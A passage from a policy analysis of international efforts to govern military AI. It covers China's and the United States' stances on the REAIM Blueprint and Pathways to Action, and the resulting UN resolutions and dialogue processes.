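| November 2023 | Political Declaration | United States | Ten measures for responsible use | Did not join |
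| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | South Korea and four co-hosts | Principles for all military AI, with a nuclear clause | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | United States and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/58 | The Netherlands and South Korea | Informal talks on military AI | Voted for |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | Mexico | Human control of whole nuclear command systems | Abstained |
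| February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Spain | More concrete policies, no nuclear clause | Did not endorse |

Reluctance to support a Western-led event does little on its own to explain China's decision. China endorsed the 2023 text produced by the Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies. It later voted for their UN resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

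Chinese experts were already suspicious of Western rule-making around the time of the Hague summit. A month after it, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su 2023), a Tsinghua report on the global governance of AI security, described non-binding "soft rules" as a tool that America and Europe use to gain an advantage and form small circles that exclude China. It interpreted the American presentations in The Hague as a bid for authority over international rules. Zhu and Su were writing as scholars, not stating government policy, but their report suggests that China could endorse a REAIM text while people in its policy world held such views. A milder version of the explanation is still plausible, in which China accepts REAIM texts when they are undemanding and otherwise prefers to work through the UN.

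One difficulty with Herman's explanation is that China helped negotiate the Blueprint, although as one of 35 countries it had much less influence than an architect would. Chinese diplomats may also have accepted a draft that their superiors in Beijing then rejected, but no public account settles this. The Lima statement fits Herman's explanation better, since China wrote it with only one other country.

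Washington had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, four months before China endorsed the Call to Action. It tightened them a year later, so Beijing may well have been angrier by the time of Seoul. But a protest works only if the other side knows about it, and Mao didn't mention chips when she had the chance. The foundation's version is more plausible because it doesn't depend on a protest. In that version, the shortage of chips is one more reason for China to avoid limits on its armed forces.

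Deference to Russia looks like the weakest of Zhao's suggested explanations. China accepted the Lima wording without Russia, and it voted for resolution 80/58 although Russia voted against. It abstained on resolution 80/23, which Russia also voted against.

The nuclear clause is a much more likely reason. China will affirm that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it did not support the Blueprint or resolution 80/23, the two texts that extend human control to the systems around that decision. It withheld support from the resolution even though it came from the UN, the forum China says it prefers. This is consistent with Zhao's argument about transparency. A statement that China's leader makes the decision reveals little about its forces, but a promise to control "all actions critical to informing and executing" it could prompt questions about radars, software and launch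 procedures. China has long been secretive about such things. The Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, which examines the 2025 white paper, found that Beijing still avoids commitments on nuclear transparency.

Even so, removing the clause might not have been enough to win China's endorsement. China stayed out of the US-led Political Declaration after Washington had removed the nuclear sentence. It also stayed out of the Pathways, which RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) confirms has no commitment on nuclear control. Neither case is conclusive. The Political Declaration was an American project, which gave China another reason to avoid it, and by February 2026 the United States was also declining to endorse REAIM's text. China's reasons for refusing may also have changed between 2024 and 2026.

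The remaining explanation is caution about commitments, which fits all seven rows of the table. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported in November 2023 that analysts also thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. But this explanation fits rather too easily, because anyone can call a text demanding once China has turned it down. The Blueprint, which promises further discussion, is not very demanding.

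China may have feared what would come after the Blueprint. The hosts had called it a first step, and the 2026 text was more concrete. A government that expects each document to go further than the last, and expects critics to cite its earlier endorsements against it, may prefer to stop endorsing early. This would also explain why China endorsed in 2023, when there was less to build on. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and a candid account from a Chinese official could disprove it.

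### Paragraph 6 and export controls

China may have objected to paragraph 6 of the Blueprint, on keeping military AI from "irresponsible actors", but this is conjecture. Washington could cite the paragraph in support of its restrictions on chips, and China has complained since 2021 about man-made barriers in science and technology. However, Zhao, Herman and Jin do not mention paragraph 6, and neither do the Chinese officials whose remarks on Seoul are public. Zhao's point about chips concerns a protest against American policy, which China could have made whatever the Blueprint contained. The paragraph's exception for civilian AI is also close to what China itself asks for.

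### The other states that stayed out

China was one of roughly 30 governments that attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. It received most of the press attention because of its military power and because it had endorsed the 2023 summit's call to action. Herman did not think 30 abstainers were necessarily a cause for concern.

Reasons specific to China, such as chips or rivalry with Washington, can hardly explain why the whole group did not endorse the Blueprint. Fear of exposing nuclear secrets can't explain it either, since nearly all of these governments, with exceptions such as India and Israel, have no nuclear weapons. India had also not endorsed the Call to Action, because it was wary of building norms outside the UN. The same concern may have kept other governments from endorsing the Blueprint in 2024, though few of them seem to have explained their decisions more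 fully than China did.

Russia was not invited to Seoul, so it had no chance to endorse or reject the Blueprint. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, Russian delegates at the UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 called the REAIM process "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. It is hard to call the group narrow when the text has 61 endorsers from several continents. The complaint about ready-made solutions has some merit, though. If 35 countries had settled the wording before the summit opened, more than 50 of the governments at the ministerial meeting in Seoul could only accept or reject it, although many had been able to give their views at the regional consultations.

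Russia is a critic with its own interests at stake. It said in Geneva that it could accept a dialogue on military AI if all the big powers took part and decided by consensus, and it proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where any single state can block a result. It had also opposed the first UN resolution on the subject. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only Russia and North Korea voted against it in committee in November 2024. China has been more accommodating. At the same Geneva meeting, it supported a new UN process and criticized only the United States, which it accused of weak oversight of its AI companies.

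## Has the Blueprint changed what states do?

There is little public evidence that the Blueprint has changed how any armed force buys, tests or uses AI. Its influence is easier to see in diplomacy, where its sponsors used its ideas in a more detailed REAIM document and a series of UN resolutions.

In January 2025 Manoj Harjani of RSIS complained that the Blueprint gave states no guidance on implementation, created no institution to help them and committed none of their money. He suggested that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group on one subject, and that endorsing states pay the Global Commission on REAIM to support the groups. He also wanted the hosts to consider making the 2024 regional consultations permanent, because governments may pay more willingly for a regional body in which they have a real say. He warned that even this would be awkward in South-East Asia, where governments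 prefer not to interfere in one another's affairs and might resist help with something as sensitive as legal reviews of weapons. The co-hosts do not seem to have set up the working groups.

### The evidence from armed forces

No defence ministry seems to have publicly cited the Blueprint when introducing a testing rule, a training course or a legal-review procedure. Such a citation would be good evidence of an effect, especially in a country that had no such measure before September 2024. Armed forces keep much of this work secret, so the Blueprint may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. But a government that changed its practice because of a text it had publicly endorsed would have good reason to say so.

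Several endorsers had military AI policies before the Blueprint, so a resemblance between a country's policy and the Blueprint is weak evidence that the Blueprint shaped it. The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO followed in 2021 with six principles close to the six in paragraph 9 of the Blueprint, including lawfulness, accountability, explainability and reliability. The influence probably ran mostly from these policies to the Blueprint. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI two months after the Seoul summit, but it was meant to carry out a British policy from 2022.

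Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Blueprint. Two years later Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, were still urging the government to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about how it uses military AI, which suggests that the endorsement had not produced firm testing rules. Meanwhile Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and in August 2026 it gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its own systems. The Blueprint does not discourage either of these, and a country can do both responsibly.

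The United States also endorsed the Blueprint, and its forces used AI heavily in the war with Iran. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they relied on the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. One American strike hit a school. Cole and Wilkinson cite allegations that the strike relied on out-of-date data, and reports that an algorithm picked the target and human oversight missed the error. The Blueprint's endorsers had not agreed on how to check that target data is current.

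The Blueprint may still have had some effect. Officials may have used it in internal arguments, or a small country may have started writing its first policy because a diplomat brought the text home from Seoul. In February 2026, however, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* still described armed forces as deploying AI under a patchwork of haphazard policies, if they had policies at all.

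### What the Pathways to Action added

The hosts tried to provide the missing guidance at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Bruun and colleagues note that the hosts had postponed it from September 2025. The resulting Pathways to Action is a list of invitations, like the Blueprint, but many of them now begin with a firmer verb, such as "conduct", "maintain" or "ensure".

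| Subject | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Encourage the development of procedures | Conduct reviews, in line with existing obligations |
| Testing | Commit to further discussion | Promote robust testing, put requirements into purchasing rules and tie each system to the uses it was tested for |
| Risk assessments | A mention in the preamble | Consider them before deployment and update them regularly |
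| Records | Staff should be able to trace a system's output | Maintain audit trails and ways to report incidents |
| Responsible official | No equivalent | Encourage a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Crisis communication | Confidence-building measures in general terms | Consider arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation |
| Data | Further discussion of governance | Strengthen protection against theft, poisoning and other tampering |

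The provision on records may be the most useful addition. An audit trail is a log of what a system produced and what people did with it. After a mistaken strike on a target that software had proposed, a good log would show the score the software gave, the data behind it and how long the officer reviewed the entry before approving it. An investigator could then tell whether the officer spent an hour on the case or approved forty entries in ten minutes. Incident reporting would also let other units with the same software learn of the error before they repeated it.

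The national focal point is a more modest idea, but it gives other governments someone to call and a legislature someone to question. The endorsers also suggested clear procedures for investigations after an operation. They warned that advances in AI, possibly including artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, might outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe.

The Pathways is still cautious. Its endorsers only "consider" risk assessments and crisis communication, and they share information on national policies "where consistent with national security". The document sets no maximum error rate and no deadline for having an audit trail. But a ministry could turn its list into a work plan, which would be hard to do with the Blueprint.

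### The Global Commission's recommendations

Much of the new detail follows the thinking of the Global Commission, whose September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argued that developers and armed forces should consider responsibility from the earliest planning of a system until its retirement. In a comparison for RSIS, Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu found two of the commission's five core recommendations in the Pathways. One was to anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, and the other was to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

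The commission's other three proposals are missing from the Pathways: a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge to states that lack it. Harjani and Liu were not surprised, since new bodies cost money to run. The endorsers promoted regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts, but did not say who would pay for them. The Pathways therefore addressed the part of Harjani's 2025 complaint about guidance, but did little about the lack of an institution and a budget.

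### Why fewer states endorsed it

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the Pathways by the closing day. Harjani and Liu counted 40 three weeks later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, listed 45 by early July. The first figure is the fairest comparison with Seoul, where 61 states had endorsed the Blueprint by the close. By the later counts, the fall was smaller than the February headlines suggested, and some governments may have needed more time.

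Of the Blueprint's four nuclear-armed endorsers, Britain, France and Pakistan are on the Spanish list and the United States is not. About two-thirds of the states on the list are in Europe, and only four (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) are in Africa.

Delegates gave Waldersee two main reasons for the fall. Some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and its European allies were so uncertain, and others disliked endorsing more concrete policies. Harjani and Liu mention the fear at the time that the United States would annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Horowitz and Kahn add that a government unsure of its standing with the great powers will find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose.

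It is hard to tell which reason mattered more, because the text became more concrete at the same summit where the United States withdrew its support. Dependence on Washington cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine all endorsed the text. The more concrete wording does not fully explain it either, if ten states were willing to endorse the same text a few weeks or months late.

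The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the underlying difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

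The comparison fits some of the Pathways better than others. An army that makes its officers spend longer on each target may well be slower than an enemy that does not. But testing software and recording its failures mostly helps the army that does it, because unreliable software endangers its own troops too. Governments would have reason to take these precautions even if no rival did, so the dilemma doesn't explain very well why they would refuse to endorse them. As with China, worry about the next document may have mattered more.

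### The American change of position

In 2024 the United States was one of the main supporters of international work on military AI. It endorsed the Blueprint in September, was gathering support for its own Political Declaration, and voted that autumn for the first UN resolution on the subject. The policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In late 2025 the United States voted against the second UN resolution, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning that the text could be the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

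The United States declined to endorse the Pathways in February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn observed that both the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. The United States also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which therefore met only informally. It stayed away from the UN talks on military AI in June. Just Security reported in July that Washington had suspended its work on the Political Declaration, although the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states.

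The Trump administration objects mainly to a UN role, holding that deciding the future of AI there would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. That objection doesn't obviously apply to REAIM, which asks for voluntary endorsements outside the UN, and according to Just Security, Washington has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role. The suspension of the Political Declaration is harder to reconcile with the objection, because the United States ran that process itself. A more general loss of interest in shared rules would explain both. The United States still helped to fund a new UN research centre on AI and security in 2026, alongside China, Russia, Britain and France.

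### From REAIM to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea began taking their agenda to the UN within two months of the Seoul summit. The General Assembly adopted their first resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and requested a report from the secretary-general, which appeared in 2025. The resolution is probably the clearest consequence of the Seoul summit, and Harjani thought it carried key ideas from REAIM into a larger forum.

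According to UNODA, the second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and asked the UN disarmament office for a written summary. The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Many participants warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat, leaves less time for human judgement and makes unintended escalation more likely. According to Klare, they discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and simple exchanges of information. They agreed on none of these. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most participants wanted to keep talking.

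Most states at the exchanges wanted a new UN process. Many saw an open-ended working group, a temporary body that any member state can join, as the obvious form. Several thought it should take on specific subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Just Security, which favours such a group, warned that diplomats were already tired after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. It also warned that the timing was awkward. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, would vote in October 2026, but many states first wanted to know what would happen to the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, and a separate conference would not decide that until November.

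On 30 October the First Committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. That sounds like more than another informal exchange but less than a working group. The sponsors may have chosen it because they did not yet know the outcome in Geneva, though this is a guess.

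On 21 November the conference on the 1981 weapons convention agreed to continue talks and "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not promise that it would be binding. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, to start negotiating a set of rules failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because the talks on autonomous weapons will continue, states have one less reason to wait before starting a process on military AI in general. It also means two sets of meetings on overlapping subjects for at least two more years.

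UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has built something close to the institution Harjani found missing. On 17 June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, for research, dialogue and training. In October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, and a project to write voluntary guidelines for the defence industry. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) noted that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The centre serves the whole UN membership and has no particular duty to carry out the Blueprint, but it gives governments a place to ask for help with tasks such as setting up a legal-review procedure.

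### Lost momentum or a larger forum

REAIM has lost support for its own documents, and its last summit ended without a host for the next. Some observers blamed the UN process for drawing governments away. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, since the same two countries lead REAIM and sponsor the UN resolutions. This shows that the founders do not regard the UN as a rival, but a foreign ministry with two or three disarmament experts may still lack time for both.

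The more hopeful view is that REAIM has done what a small group of middle powers could do, by trying out ideas and then taking them to a UN body where every state has a vote. There is considerable evidence for this. China has backed the UN process but did not endorse the last two REAIM texts. Working through the UN also addresses the longstanding complaint by Brazil, India and South Africa about norms being made outside it.

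But the two numbers aren't comparable, because the 171 states voted for a dialogue, while the 45 endorsed audit trails, incident reports and legal reviews. The UN took up mainly the subject and the general principles, and the practical measures have stayed with the smaller group. If the structured dialogue also took up some of these measures, that would be a real success for REAIM. A consensus rule might bring in Russia and perhaps the United States, but it would make that success less likely.

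Kenya announced at the June meetings that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the organisers could use it to give countries of the global South better access to the companies and researchers who build the technology. Horowitz and Kahn would like REAIM to take over some of the training and expert help that the Political Declaration used to offer. Harjani and Liu think the summit may have to do without another outcome document and concentrate on putting safeguards into practice. Delegations could start by reporting whether they have appointed a responsible official and what they have found in their audit trails.
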